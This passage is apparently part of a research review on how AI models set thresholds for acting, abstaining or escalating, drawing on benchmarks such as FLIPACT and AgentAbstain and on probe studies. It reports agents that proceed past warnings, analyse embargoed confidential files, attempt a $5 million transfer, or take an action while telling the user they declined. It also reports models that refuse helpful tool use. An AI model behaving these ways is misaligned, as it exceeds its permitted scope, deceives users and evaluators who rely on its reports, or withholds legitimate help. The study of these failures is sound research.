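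The main test has 1,880 questions, half with the answer yes. The researchers gave it to 44 open models and fitted a curve to each one's answers:

chance of answering yes = σ(a × (evidence − τ))

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The slope, a, measures discrimination. The criterion, τ, is the amount of evidence at which the model recommends the tool half the time. It should be near zero, and a positive value means the model requires too much evidence before recommending the tool.

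### Mostly reluctant, at least when asked

For 21 of the 39 models that answered without reasoning first, the curve gave a criterion inside the range of the scale. Eighteen of those 21 were too reluctant. The median model approved 47% of the helpful uses, 40% of the slight overshoots, and 15% of the harmful uses.

Approval jumped once the tool pointed in the right direction, then stayed roughly flat from +1 to +3, so how much the tool would help made little difference. Nine of the 21 models never approved even half of the uses at any level of evidence, so their τ is extrapolated from the fitted curve. τ also comes out larger for models with poor discrimination. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on its sign and on the order of the models, and a τ of 2 shouldn't be read as twice the reluctance of a τ of 1.

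Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, differed much more in their threshold for using a tool than in their ability to tell warranted uses from unwarranted ones. The January 2025 release had a τ of +2.18 and approved about 44% of warranted uses and 22% of unwarranted ones. The June 2025 release had a τ of −1.10 and approved about 76% and 48%. On those rates, d', which measures the ability to tell the two apart, was about 0.6 for the January release and 0.8 for the June release.

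The reversed wordings, where "no" means using the tool, show how much of this reluctance is only a preference for the word "no". If a model has a true threshold t and a preference for "no" of size b, its criterion is t + b on the normal question and t − b on the reversed one. GLM-4-32B and gemma-2-27b have similar criteria on the normal question, +2.56 and +2.50. For GLM, t is −0.86 and b is +3.42, so it says no to nearly everything, including the suggestion that using the tool is a mistake. For Gemma, t is +2.80 and b is −0.30, so it really is reluctant to use the tool.

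Twelve models remained reluctant in this check, but only seven did so clearly under all three reversed wordings. The other five gave mixed or unusable results on at least one wording.

Most agents reason before they act, so these figures probably overstate their reluctance. When the researchers switched reasoning on, τ fell by about one point in four models, including Qwen3.5-27B, though it stayed above zero. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B approved a rivet gun it had previously rejected for a joint that was coming apart, and still rejected it for a jammed joint. But reasoning made Qwen3-32B slightly more reluctant.

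### A criterion that doesn't travel

When2Call, the tool-calling benchmark on which Gemma and Phi erred in opposite directions, has the model choose among four replies to a request: call a tool, ask for missing information, say that it can't answer, or answer directly. Calling a tool is right for 1,295 of the requests and wrong for 2,357.

Models that discriminated well on FLIPACT also tended to do so on When2Call (a correlation of 0.67) and on two of three other benchmarks. Their thresholds (τ) were less consistent across benchmarks. Thresholds on FLIPACT had almost no correlation with those on When2Call or on QuestBench (−0.02), where a model judges whether it has enough information to answer. The correlation was 0.19 with When2Tool, where a model judges whether it needs a tool, and 0.51 with BFCL, a test of calling software functions. The BFCL correlation fell to 0.21 without the three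 models with the lowest τ.

Qwen3-14B, for instance, was reluctant under every reversed wording of FLIPACT, but on When2Call its criterion leaned toward calling the tool, as did those of about two thirds of the models with a usable score. That proportion is uncertain because When2Call's four replies shift its zero point, but the shift can't explain why the order of the models changes between the two tests. Open models don't seem to have a general readiness to use tools that a developer could measure once, so developers have to measure the threshold for the kind of tool call the agent will make.

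### How the threshold should change during a task

In these tests the model makes one decision about one case, but an agent in the middle of a long task can continue, see the results and ask later. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out when a small model should hand a task to a stronger one. The same reasoning applies to handing a task to a person, though the downsides differ.

The agent compares two costs at each step. Handing over costs something in itself, and the helper may still get the answer wrong. Carrying on means paying for the remaining steps and risking the agent's own error. Setting the two equal gives the confidence below which the agent should hand over:

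threshold = q − (handover cost / error cost) + (remaining steps × cost per step / error cost)

where q is the chance that the helper is right. With a perfect helper and no steps left, this is the rule that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use.

Shaikh's simulation assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.15 to a handover, and 0.002 to each of the task's 40 steps. The helper is right 90% of the time, so handing over has an expected loss of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 at any point. An agent that is 80% confident after the first step has an expected loss of 39 × 0.002 + 0.20 = 0.278 if it carries on, so it should hand over. With the same confidence after step 30, its expected loss from carrying on is only 10 × 0.002 + 0.20 = 0.22, so it should finish the task. The confidence needed to carry on falls from 82.8% after the first step to 79% halfway through and 75% at the end.

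This simple rule makes agents give up too early because it compares handing over now with never handing over, and leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. In the simulation, the agent solved 60% of tasks by itself, so it started well below the rule's threshold of 82.8%. Under the rule, it handed over 62% of tasks after a single step and 68% in all, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. The best policy, which Shaikh calculated by working backwards from the last step, handed over 40% and got 96.0% right, at a lower running cost. Its threshold was 2% at the beginning and 8% shortly before the end, then rose to 75% at the last step, when no more evidence could arrive.

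When the penalty for each step was ten times as large, the best threshold instead started near 100%, dropped to about 20% near step 37, and then rose again. Whether an agent should become more or less willing to ask as a task goes on depends on how much is lost by waiting and how much the agent learns from it.

Shaikh also tested handovers between two real coding models on 257 short programming tasks, using one constant threshold. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks by itself. When it could hand over partway through, the pair solved 74.7%. The pair also generated slightly fewer tokens (the pieces of words that models produce) than the small model alone, because the small model abandoned many hopeless attempts early. This comparison counts tokens from both models equally, although a token from the large model takes more computation to produce.

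The experiment also shows how easy it is to choose the wrong q. The large model solved 80.9% of all the tasks, but only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the small model failed. An agent mostly hands over hard cases, so the helper's average success rate overstates how often it will solve them. With the costs above, lowering q from 81% to 56% lowers the final threshold from 66% to 41%.

All of these rules fail when an agent is confident but wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing attempts in the simulation look like successes, the share of right answers fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help less often.

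### Carrying on past an obstacle

Delaying a handover carries little penalty in the simulation because nothing the agent does beforehand can cause harm. But a travel agent that cancels a flight and then finds no replacement can't undo the damage by asking for help. Before an irreversible step, the agent should therefore use a higher confidence threshold than the formula gives, or check first.

Agents often misjudge when to act and when to ask a person. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of office and household tasks in simulated software. In each pair, the agent should complete one task, while the other has a single change, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions, a broken tool or a confidentiality notice, that should make it stop and refuse or ask a question. An agent passes only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always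 acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, scoring 59.5% and 59.4%. On average, the models handled 81% of the unaltered tasks correctly but only 59% of the altered ones.

The paper also reports d' and c, with stopping as the action, so a positive c means the agent has a high threshold for stopping and tends to go ahead. The last two columns follow from those values.

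| Model | d' | c | Stops when it should | Stops when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 80% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 | 68% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 66% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | 0.49 | 56% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 | 46% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 | 46% | 5% |

All 17 models had a positive c, and the result was statistically significant for 15 of them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 discriminate about equally well but differ greatly in their threshold for stopping. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, discrimination hardly changed, but the threshold for stopping rose. Liu and colleagues suggest that training that rewards action would produce this pattern, though they did not examine the training.

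FLIPACT found mostly reluctant models, whereas the agents in AgentAbstain tend to go ahead. The two tests share almost no models, but the situation could also matter. In FLIPACT the model gives an opinion on somebody else's use of a tool, while in AgentAbstain a user has told it to get something done.

A low threshold for stopping isn't always better. Half the tasks in the test contain an obstacle, which must be a far higher share than in ordinary work. If one task in 20 had one, Claude Opus 4.7 would wrongly stop about 130 more times than Gemini 3 Flash in 1,000 tasks and catch about 17 more obstacles. Its caution would be worthwhile only if missing an obstacle were roughly seven or eight times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, which is surely true for a bank transfer but may not be for a calendar entry.

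In this test, agents barely adjusted to such differences by themselves. They correctly handled 58.5% of the altered tasks when the job involved changing something, such as deleting files, and 61.8% when it only required a report. Three models tried to send $5 million from a personal account holding less than $5,000, and failed only because the funds weren't there.

The software around a model, often called a harness, also affects the threshold, so a measurement made in one harness may not hold in another. Claude Opus 4.7 handled 79% of altered tasks and 76% of sound ones correctly in Anthropic's own harness, but 92% and 70% in another harness, OpenClaw. GPT-5.5's results hardly changed when it moved to OpenClaw.

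Some obstacles appear only after the agent starts working, such as an error from a tool. Of the agents that failed on these, 74% had received the warning in a tool's output and gone ahead anyway, 23% never came across it, and 3% had already acted. In one such task, the user wanted a flight cancelled only if a verification step succeeded, but the verification tool was broken. GPT-5 refused to cancel after four failed attempts at verification, while GPT-5.5 cancelled after five.

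The 74% includes agents that may not have understood what they had received. In another task, agents had location records that put a pedestrian in two places seven kilometres apart within ten minutes. None of the models the paper lists for this case noticed that this was impossible, which is a failure of discrimination, not a badly set threshold.

Newer models may be better at staying within their limits. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is hard or impossible. Without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement in one kind of overstepping, but an agent could also score zero by giving up too soon. The result would be easier to interpret alongside the share of difficult but permitted tasks that each model completed.

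### Stopping without saying why

An agent that stops at the right moment can still fail its user by not mentioning the obstacle. In 17.8% of the altered tasks, agents avoided the harmful action but never refused, asked a question or reported a problem. Liu and colleagues count these cases as failures because the user has nothing to act on.

If silent halts counted as successes, the models' average on the altered tasks would rise from 59% to 77%, close to their 81% on the sound ones. Kimi K2.5 would rise from 52% to 91%. Because the values of c above depend on what the agents wrote, they partly reflect silence and overstate how often agents went ahead. A developer whose agent halts silently needs to make it report problems, and lowering its threshold for stopping would not fix that.

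Other agents reported an obstacle and carried on. GPT-5.4 noted that a file was confidential and under embargo, then analyzed it anyway. In another task, an agent told the user that a required word-counting tool was missing, then completed the remaining steps. This agent was either GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Flash, the two models listed for that group of cases.

In the rarest and most misleading failure, the agent took the action but told the user that it had declined or needed clarification. This happened in 2.6% of the altered tasks. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did it in about one in ten of the altered tasks that involved changing something. A monitor that read only the agent's final message would have recorded those runs as correct stops, so evaluators also have to check the log of tool calls.

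## Where the step from knowing to acting breaks

An agent that reports that a file is confidential and then analyses it anyway has recognised the situation but taken the wrong action. As a model reads a case, it builds an internal representation of it. If asked for a probability, the model turns that representation into a stated probability, then turns the probability into an action. Otherwise, it goes straight from the representation to an answer. Experiments have found failures at each step, and a wrong threshold explains only some of them.

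### From internal representation to stated probability

Researchers use probes to test what a model represents. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). If a probe predicts whether the model's answers are correct more accurately than the model's stated confidence does, the activations contain information that the stated confidence leaves out.

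Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* for a model trained to forecast world events. The probe's estimates matched the actual share of correct forecasts much more closely than the model's stated confidence did. The same was true of two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

The forecasting model was overconfident. If we use an overconfident model's stated confidence to infer how heavily it weighs errors against escalations, the result will be distorted. Suppose an agent acts alone only when its stated confidence is above 90%. That threshold implies that it treats an error as ten times as bad as an escalation. But if its answers at that level are right only 75% of the time, its behaviour implies that it treats an error as only four times as bad.

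The researchers fitted the probe to known outcomes, so its better calibration is unsurprising, and a simple correction to the stated confidence might close the gap. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives stronger evidence of lost information, because its probe also had a higher AUROC than the stated confidence, and rescaling cannot remove that difference. The probe, trained on one set of trivia questions, stayed calibrated on three other sets of factual questions. On mathematics problems it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

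A model's stated confidence may also depend partly on what the model is about to do. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer a question and report their confidence, then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The reported confidence tracked that later decision more closely than it tracked whether the answer was right. If confidence reports do partly reflect the coming decision, they will match the model's actions better than an estimate of correctness alone would, and the step from confidence to action will look more reliable than it is.

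### From stated probability to action

Yamin and colleagues built their October 2026 benchmark from decisions like the one about the failing student. They took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, in areas such as finance, medicine, education and equipment failure, and wrote a short description of each. As in the revealed-preference study, they first asked each model how likely the event was without mentioning any action or cost, and averaged five answers to get its elicited probability. They then asked for an action and a new probability in a fresh context.

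Only the costs and the wording changed. Five pairs of costs put the threshold for acting, which no prompt stated, at 9.1%, 16.7%, 50%, 83.3% or 90.9%. The same costs appeared in eight framings, including a preventive intervention, an insurance policy, a bet, a certain payment versus an uncertain one, and a bare ratio of losses. With two repetitions, each model made 16,000 decisions per prompt style.

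The benchmark uses two measures:

- Belief distortion error is the average absolute difference between the elicited probability and the one the model reports with its decision.
- Belief-conditional decision error is the share of decisions that contradict the probability reported in the same response, given the costs.

Suppose a model's elicited probability that a student will drop out is 20%, and the threshold for stepping in is 9.1%, but the model does nothing, so the student gets no support. If it reports 20% again with its decision, it has misapplied the costs, which is a decision error with no distortion. If it now reports 5%, its inaction follows correctly from that figure, but the costs have shifted its estimate by 15 points.

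Stated probabilities also vary by chance from one answer to the next, so Yamin and colleagues estimated the distortion error a model would have even if the payoffs had no effect on the probability it stated. They called this error the floor. The excess distortion is √(error² − floor²), so an error of 0.20 with a floor of 0.12 gives an excess of 0.16.

The tests covered six small models, versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 with 2 to 12 billion parameters. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, each model contradicted the probability it gave in the same response in between a quarter and a half of its decisions, and larger models did hardly any better. A model that ignored the costs and always acted above 50% would contradict itself in about 30% of these decisions if its probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Mentioning payoffs also moved the stated probabilities, with an excess distortion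 of 16 to 24 percentage points.

Asking for reasoning cut contradictions to 5–8% of decisions for Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models. The smaller models still contradicted themselves in 15–50% of decisions with reasoning or a worked example. The excess distortion stayed between 10 and 27 points across the six models, so reasoning helped the better models apply the costs more than it helped models in general keep their probabilities steady.

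In another version of the test, half the prompts replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail of about the same length. A model can't calculate a threshold from such a prompt, so it should report a probability, name whichever costs are missing and make no decision. Without reasoning, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11–43% of prompts, while labelling every prompt complete would have scored 50%. Reasoning and worked examples helped the larger models, but none got above 87%.

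These results apply to small models. Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models switched almost entirely at one probability. But Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found mismatches between confidence and action in models that were strong at the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In one experiment, Pal and colleagues asked seven models how likely future events were, then showed them a prediction market's price and asked them to bet. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. Six of the seven had chosen the right side every time in a warm-up with a fair coin, so most of them understood the task. Seeing the market's price could reasonably move a model's estimate towards that price, but this would only justify a smaller bet on the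 same side.

In another experiment, models could look up a trivia answer with a search tool if they were unsure. Because "unsure" has no fixed meaning, the researchers tested only whether models searched more often as their confidence fell. Most did so to a moderate degree. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small showed almost no relationship between confidence and searching under one of the two confidence measures, so no single threshold could describe when they searched. When a user challenged an answer, models sometimes abandoned answers they were confident in and defended doubtful ones.

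Better calibration barely predicted more consistent behaviour (average rank correlation 0.17), while accuracy on the task predicted it better (0.51). With only seven models these figures are rough, but they give no reason to expect that calibrating a model will make it act on its probabilities.

Some of the mismatch may come from how Pal and colleagues measured confidence. Confidence based on how often a model repeated the same answer matched its actions better than stated confidence did (0.61 against 0.36, where 1 is perfect consistency), although the two measures were about equally well calibrated. They accept that their measures may all miss the belief a model acts on, and that a model may have no such fixed belief.

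*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that penalties for wrong answers had too little effect on whether models answered. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence correctly stayed the same, but they kept answering even when abstaining had become the better choice. This differs from the failure in the small models that Yamin and colleagues tested, where the costs changed the probability, even though it should not depend on them.

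### From internal representation to answer

Most models in use never state a probability. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared what such a model represents with what it recommends. Qwen 2.5 7B read 400 patient cases, of which physicians had labelled 144 as hazards needing action and 256 as benign. It replied in free text, which a keyword search then classified. The model caught 65 of the hazards (45.1%) and flagged 40 of the benign cases (15.6%). A probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

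The researchers then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the model's activations while it answered. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down individually. It had caught 35% of the hazards.

| Change to the activations | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|---|
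| Hazard-related concepts set to zero | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard-related features turned up | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 1 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
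| Random direction, strength 1 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing Steerling's concepts did no better than changing random ones, probably because the concepts had little influence on the output (99.92% of their activations were below 0.01). For Qwen, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features. Of its features, 3,695 were associated with hazards, but turning up the top 20 changed no answers. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change.

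Activation patching and the steering vector are nearly the same method. Both take the average difference between Qwen's activations on detected and missed hazards and add it while the model answers, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. This helped only at high strength. A random direction at strength 5 made results worse, so the effect is probably real. However, there was no random control at strength 10, where the vector still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

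The comparison measures only how each method affects the hazard cases. Just lowering Qwen's threshold for flagging would also correct some misses and lose few detections, but it would flag more benign patients. The comparison would have to include false alarms to show that the steering vector did better than that.

### Why 98.2 minus 45.1 is not a gap in knowledge

Basu and colleagues subtract the hit rate from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. But the AUROC summarises how well the probe separates hazards from benign cases across all thresholds, whereas the hit rate measures the model's answers at only one. A model could use everything the probe finds and still show the same gap. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an AUROC of 98.2% corresponds to a d' of about 3.0. With a very high threshold for flagging,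 a model that discriminated this well would catch 45% of hazards and flag only 0.1% of benign cases, which would produce the 53-point gap even though only the threshold was at fault.

Qwen's false-alarm rate of 15.6% shows that its problem goes beyond the threshold. Its hit and false-alarm rates give a d' of 0.89, or an AUROC of about 0.735, so the like-for-like gap between Qwen and the probe is about 25 points of AUROC. The gap in accuracy is similar, at 96.3% for the probe and 70.3% for Qwen's answers. At the same 15.6% false-alarm rate, the probe would catch roughly 97% of hazards, 52 points more than Qwen, which is close to the published gap only by coincidence. Lowering Qwen's threshold until it caught 90% of hazards would make it flag about 65% of benign cases.

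Even a like-for-like comparison may overstate how much information Qwen's answers failed to use, because the keyword search missed many recommendations phrased for a care coordinator, such as advice to contact the patient's provider. A refined search raised the hit rate to 72.9%.

The probe may also have picked up the source or wording of a case rather than its medical danger. Physicians wrote half of the cases for the study, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other 200 are real patient messages, and 188 of them are benign. A classifier that only recognised which half a case came from would be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.83. The probe already reached 0.96 at the first layer, where the network has done little processing, so it probably got much of the answer from the wording.

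A better test would train and evaluate the probe separately within each half and compare it with a classifier that only counts words. It would also compare the probe with a graded score from the model's output, such as the probability of flagging a case, instead of a yes or no extracted from text.

### Deciding while writing an answer

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) used a graded score of this kind to study assistants that store a user's preferences and have to decide which ones suit the task. Over-personalisation means using a preference where it doesn't belong, such as putting jokes in a letter to a court because the user likes them.

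Gemma 4 31B correctly labeled 99% of the unsuitable preferences "suppress" on one benchmark when it only had to choose between "apply" and "suppress". But when it had to write the response itself, it used them nearly every time, scoring 9.44 out of 10 for leakage. All four models in the main analysis showed a similar contrast. Probes could still read the correct label from a model's activations while it was working on a response.

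To find where the models failed, the researchers had them label the preferences and then write the response in the same reply. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the most common problem was a wrong label that the response followed, rather than a correct label that it ignored. The same models had usually labelled the preferences better when labelling was their only task. Ministral 3 8B, for instance, suppressed 84% of the unsuitable preferences when it only labelled them, but 19% when it also wrote the response.

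The decision score is the log-probability of "apply" minus that of "suppress". Telling the model that it would also have to write a response raised the average score in all 12 combinations, by 0.3 to 5.2. For Ministral 3 14B on one benchmark, the score rose by 2.4, which multiplies the odds of applying a preference by more than 11. When the extra task was only to output a fixed phrase, the score stayed about the same or fell. Jang and colleagues call the rise an apply bias, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold for applying a preference.

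Discrimination mostly held up. The change in AUROC was within the margin of error in 11 of the 12 combinations. However, nine of the changes were downward, and the margins for Ministral 8B were wide enough that a real loss of about 0.05 could go undetected.

If the bias is a shift in the threshold, subtracting a constant from the score should undo it, and it largely did. After the researchers estimated the shift on separate examples and subtracted it, Ministral 8B's correct suppressions on the same benchmark rose from 15% to 71% of the test cases. Labelling the preferences in a separate call, then giving the model those labels as it wrote, led to less leakage than ordinary responses in every combination. But when the model had to infer preferences from earlier conversation, the separate call worked less well for both Ministral models than labelling and answering together.

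A threshold measured with a bare question may therefore be wrong for a model that also has to write a reply. Such a shift could partly explain why models in medical triage gave less urgent advice in free text than when choosing an urgency level, though nobody has tested this.

### A misplaced threshold or a misread representation

Moving a threshold changes how many cases a model acts on but not how it ranks them. If the model ranks cases worse than chance, no threshold can help. With a d' of −1, for example, a threshold low enough to catch 84% of the true cases would also flag 98% of the others. A bias towards one answer can't produce such a ranking either. Laubrock (2026) makes this point in *Represented but misread* about models that rated human writing as more machine-like than machine writing. Such a model must be misreading its own representation.

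Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) developed a way to tell these faults apart in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* In their main experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had to judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964. They attribute most of the gap between the probe and the model's answers to the threshold.

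The researchers then looked at the answer score, the model's preference for yes over no just before it answers. This score had an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the information had reached the output. But the average score was 4.6 standard deviations on the yes side of the threshold, and even the least convincing conclusions got a yes. Moving the threshold by one fitted amount raised accuracy to 81% on held-out logical structures. The probe reached 90%, so the threshold accounts for 31 of the 40 points between the model and the probe. The other nine come from information that the answer score doesn't capture.

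Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect as moving the threshold. The average score moved to the middle, the order of the cases stayed largely the same, and accuracy rose to 82%. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt wording, accuracy fell steadily as the scores moved away from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93), while discrimination changed much less.

The method compares the probe's AUROC with that of the answer score:

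| Model and task | Probe AUROC | Answer-score AUROC | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | 0.96 | 0.89 | Mainly a misplaced threshold |
| Qwen3-4B, logic, answering with arbitrary letters | 0.99 (with yes or no) | 0.03 | Representation read in reverse |
| Qwen3-0.6B, short paths on a grid | 0.70 | 0.59 | Weak representation, partly lost before the answer |
| Qwen3-0.6B, long paths on a grid | 0.58 | 0.54 | Little information to recover |

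In the second row, the model had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. An AUROC of 0.03 means it scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one only 3% of the time. It had separated the two kinds almost perfectly but attached the wrong letter to each. Fitting a new threshold left accuracy at about 50%, while reversing the answers would have made nearly all of them right.

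Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, explained such gaps differently. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the model's choice, and concluded that models encode knowledge that they fail to use. Villuri and colleagues reply that the answer scores may already contain much of this knowledge, so researchers should call it hidden only if a probe beats those scores. Both accounts could be right, since multiple-choice questions often use letters, and Villuri and colleagues found reversed answers with letters.

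Probe results also need to be checked. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe could still identify valid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.82, because many of the false conclusions sounded implausible. When the false conclusions used the same words in different roles, the AUROC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, which is much better evidence that the model had worked out the logic.

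Some errors come from how the model words its reply, not from the threshold or the representation. Qwen3-8B did worse than the 4B model when answering freely (85% against 93%), mostly because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". Taking the answer from its scores instead gave 94%.

These experiments used artificial tasks and models of at most eight billion parameters. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally. If one kind did more harm than the other, a developer would fit the threshold that minimizes total harm. The developer would have to refit it for each prompt, because a threshold fitted to one wording was only 63–75% accurate on wordings that shifted the scores by a different amount.

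Evaluators can't see the answer scores of many commercial models, but they can ask such a model for probabilities, or vary the stated penalties for errors and measure how its hit and false-alarm rates change. If both rates rise together along a good ROC curve, the threshold is probably at fault. If the hit rate is no higher than the false-alarm rate, as with ChatGPT Health's crisis-line alert, moving the threshold will not help.

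## How training produces a threshold

Any training that scores a model's choices makes acting worthwhile above some probability, so a model can acquire a threshold that nobody chose. The referral formula gives this threshold, with points in place of harm. If a needless referral earns *a* points fewer than the right decision, and a missed emergency *b* points fewer, the model maximises its expected score by referring when the risk is above *a* / (*a* + *b*). Scoring by accuracy treats the two errors as equal, so it sets the threshold at 50%, as Elkan noted of standard classifiers. Training on accuracy would therefore teach a model with perfect risk estimates to send home a patient with a 20% chance of an emergency. Canale's reward for closing security alerts similarly favoured closure whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%.

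### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this reasoning to tests in which a model can either answer a question or decline. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. To set the threshold for answering at 75%, the penalty has to be 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2 and should decline. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, but a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.) This is the agent's rule for escalating again, since declining gives up 1 point compared with a right answer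 and a wrong answer gives up 4.

With no penalty for wrong answers, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average, which is never worse than the 0 for declining. The threshold for answering is then 0%, so a model should guess however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, shows the effect on rankings. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often declines and makes far fewer errors.

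Developers who use accuracy to choose between models, data and training methods will therefore tend to favour a low threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer guided by accuracy would reject it. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but we can only infer that it explains how released models behave. All four models answered too readily. When the prompt stated a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 for wrong answers, they scored below zero, which means that fewer than 75% or 90%, respectively, of the answers they chose to give were right. Either overconfidence or a low threshold for answering could explain this.

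In reinforcement learning, the score changes the model directly, and experiments have tested its effects. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding only right answers often worsens calibration and increases wrong answers in subjects outside the training. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning made models more likely to answer mathematics problems that have no answer. When such problems made up 10% of the training data, the models became more cautious with little loss of accuracy, but at 50% they could become worse at ordinary problems.

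Training can miss the threshold that its scoring rule implies. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gave search agents a reward of 0.05 for refusing to answer. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one nothing, refusing would earn more on average only when the chance of being right was below 5%. But an agent trained from scratch with this reward ended up refusing 99.9% of the time. This is probably because an untrained agent is right so rarely that refusing earns more at first, and an agent that always refuses never learns that it could earn more by answering.

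### Learning from example answers

Pretraining, which teaches a model to predict the next word of a text, scores the model's probabilities instead of its choices. The model scores best when the probability it gives each word matches the word's true frequency, so this stage encourages calibration and sets no threshold for acting. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations. Laubrock's study of authorship judgements followed models through this stage and later ones.

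Laubrock compared six base models, which had only been pretrained, with their post-trained versions. The models had between 4 and 12 billion parameters and judged whether a human or an AI had written each of a set of German texts: 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock measured discrimination from how strongly the models' answer scores favored "AI" over "human". The answers themselves would have been little use for this, since in 23 of 36 combinations of model and text type, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

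Probes on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d' of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well, so the clues were easy to detect, but the models made little use of them in their answers. Post-training lowered the d' of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), which a shift in the threshold could not have caused. For Gemma 3 12B on the textbook summaries, d' fell from 1.64 to 0.68.

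Post-training also changed how the models used a stated base rate, which does affect the threshold. The prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as either 20% or 80%. These shares correspond to odds of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, so going from 20% to 80% should multiply a model's odds for every text by 16, which raises the log-odds by 2.77. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40, or 6–51% of the right amount. Five of the six post-trained models overreacted, with rises of 3.67 to 10.93, or 1.3 to 3.9 times the right amount. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, still underreacted.

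If a text gives no evidence either way and the prompt gives the share of AI texts as 20%, the right estimate is 20%. If the models respond equally to shares above and below 50%, the most responsive base model would estimate 33%, and the post-trained model that overreacted most would estimate 0.4%. When true cases are rare, a model that underreacts to the stated share will flag too many cases and one that overreacts will flag too few, even if both apply the correct threshold to their own estimates.

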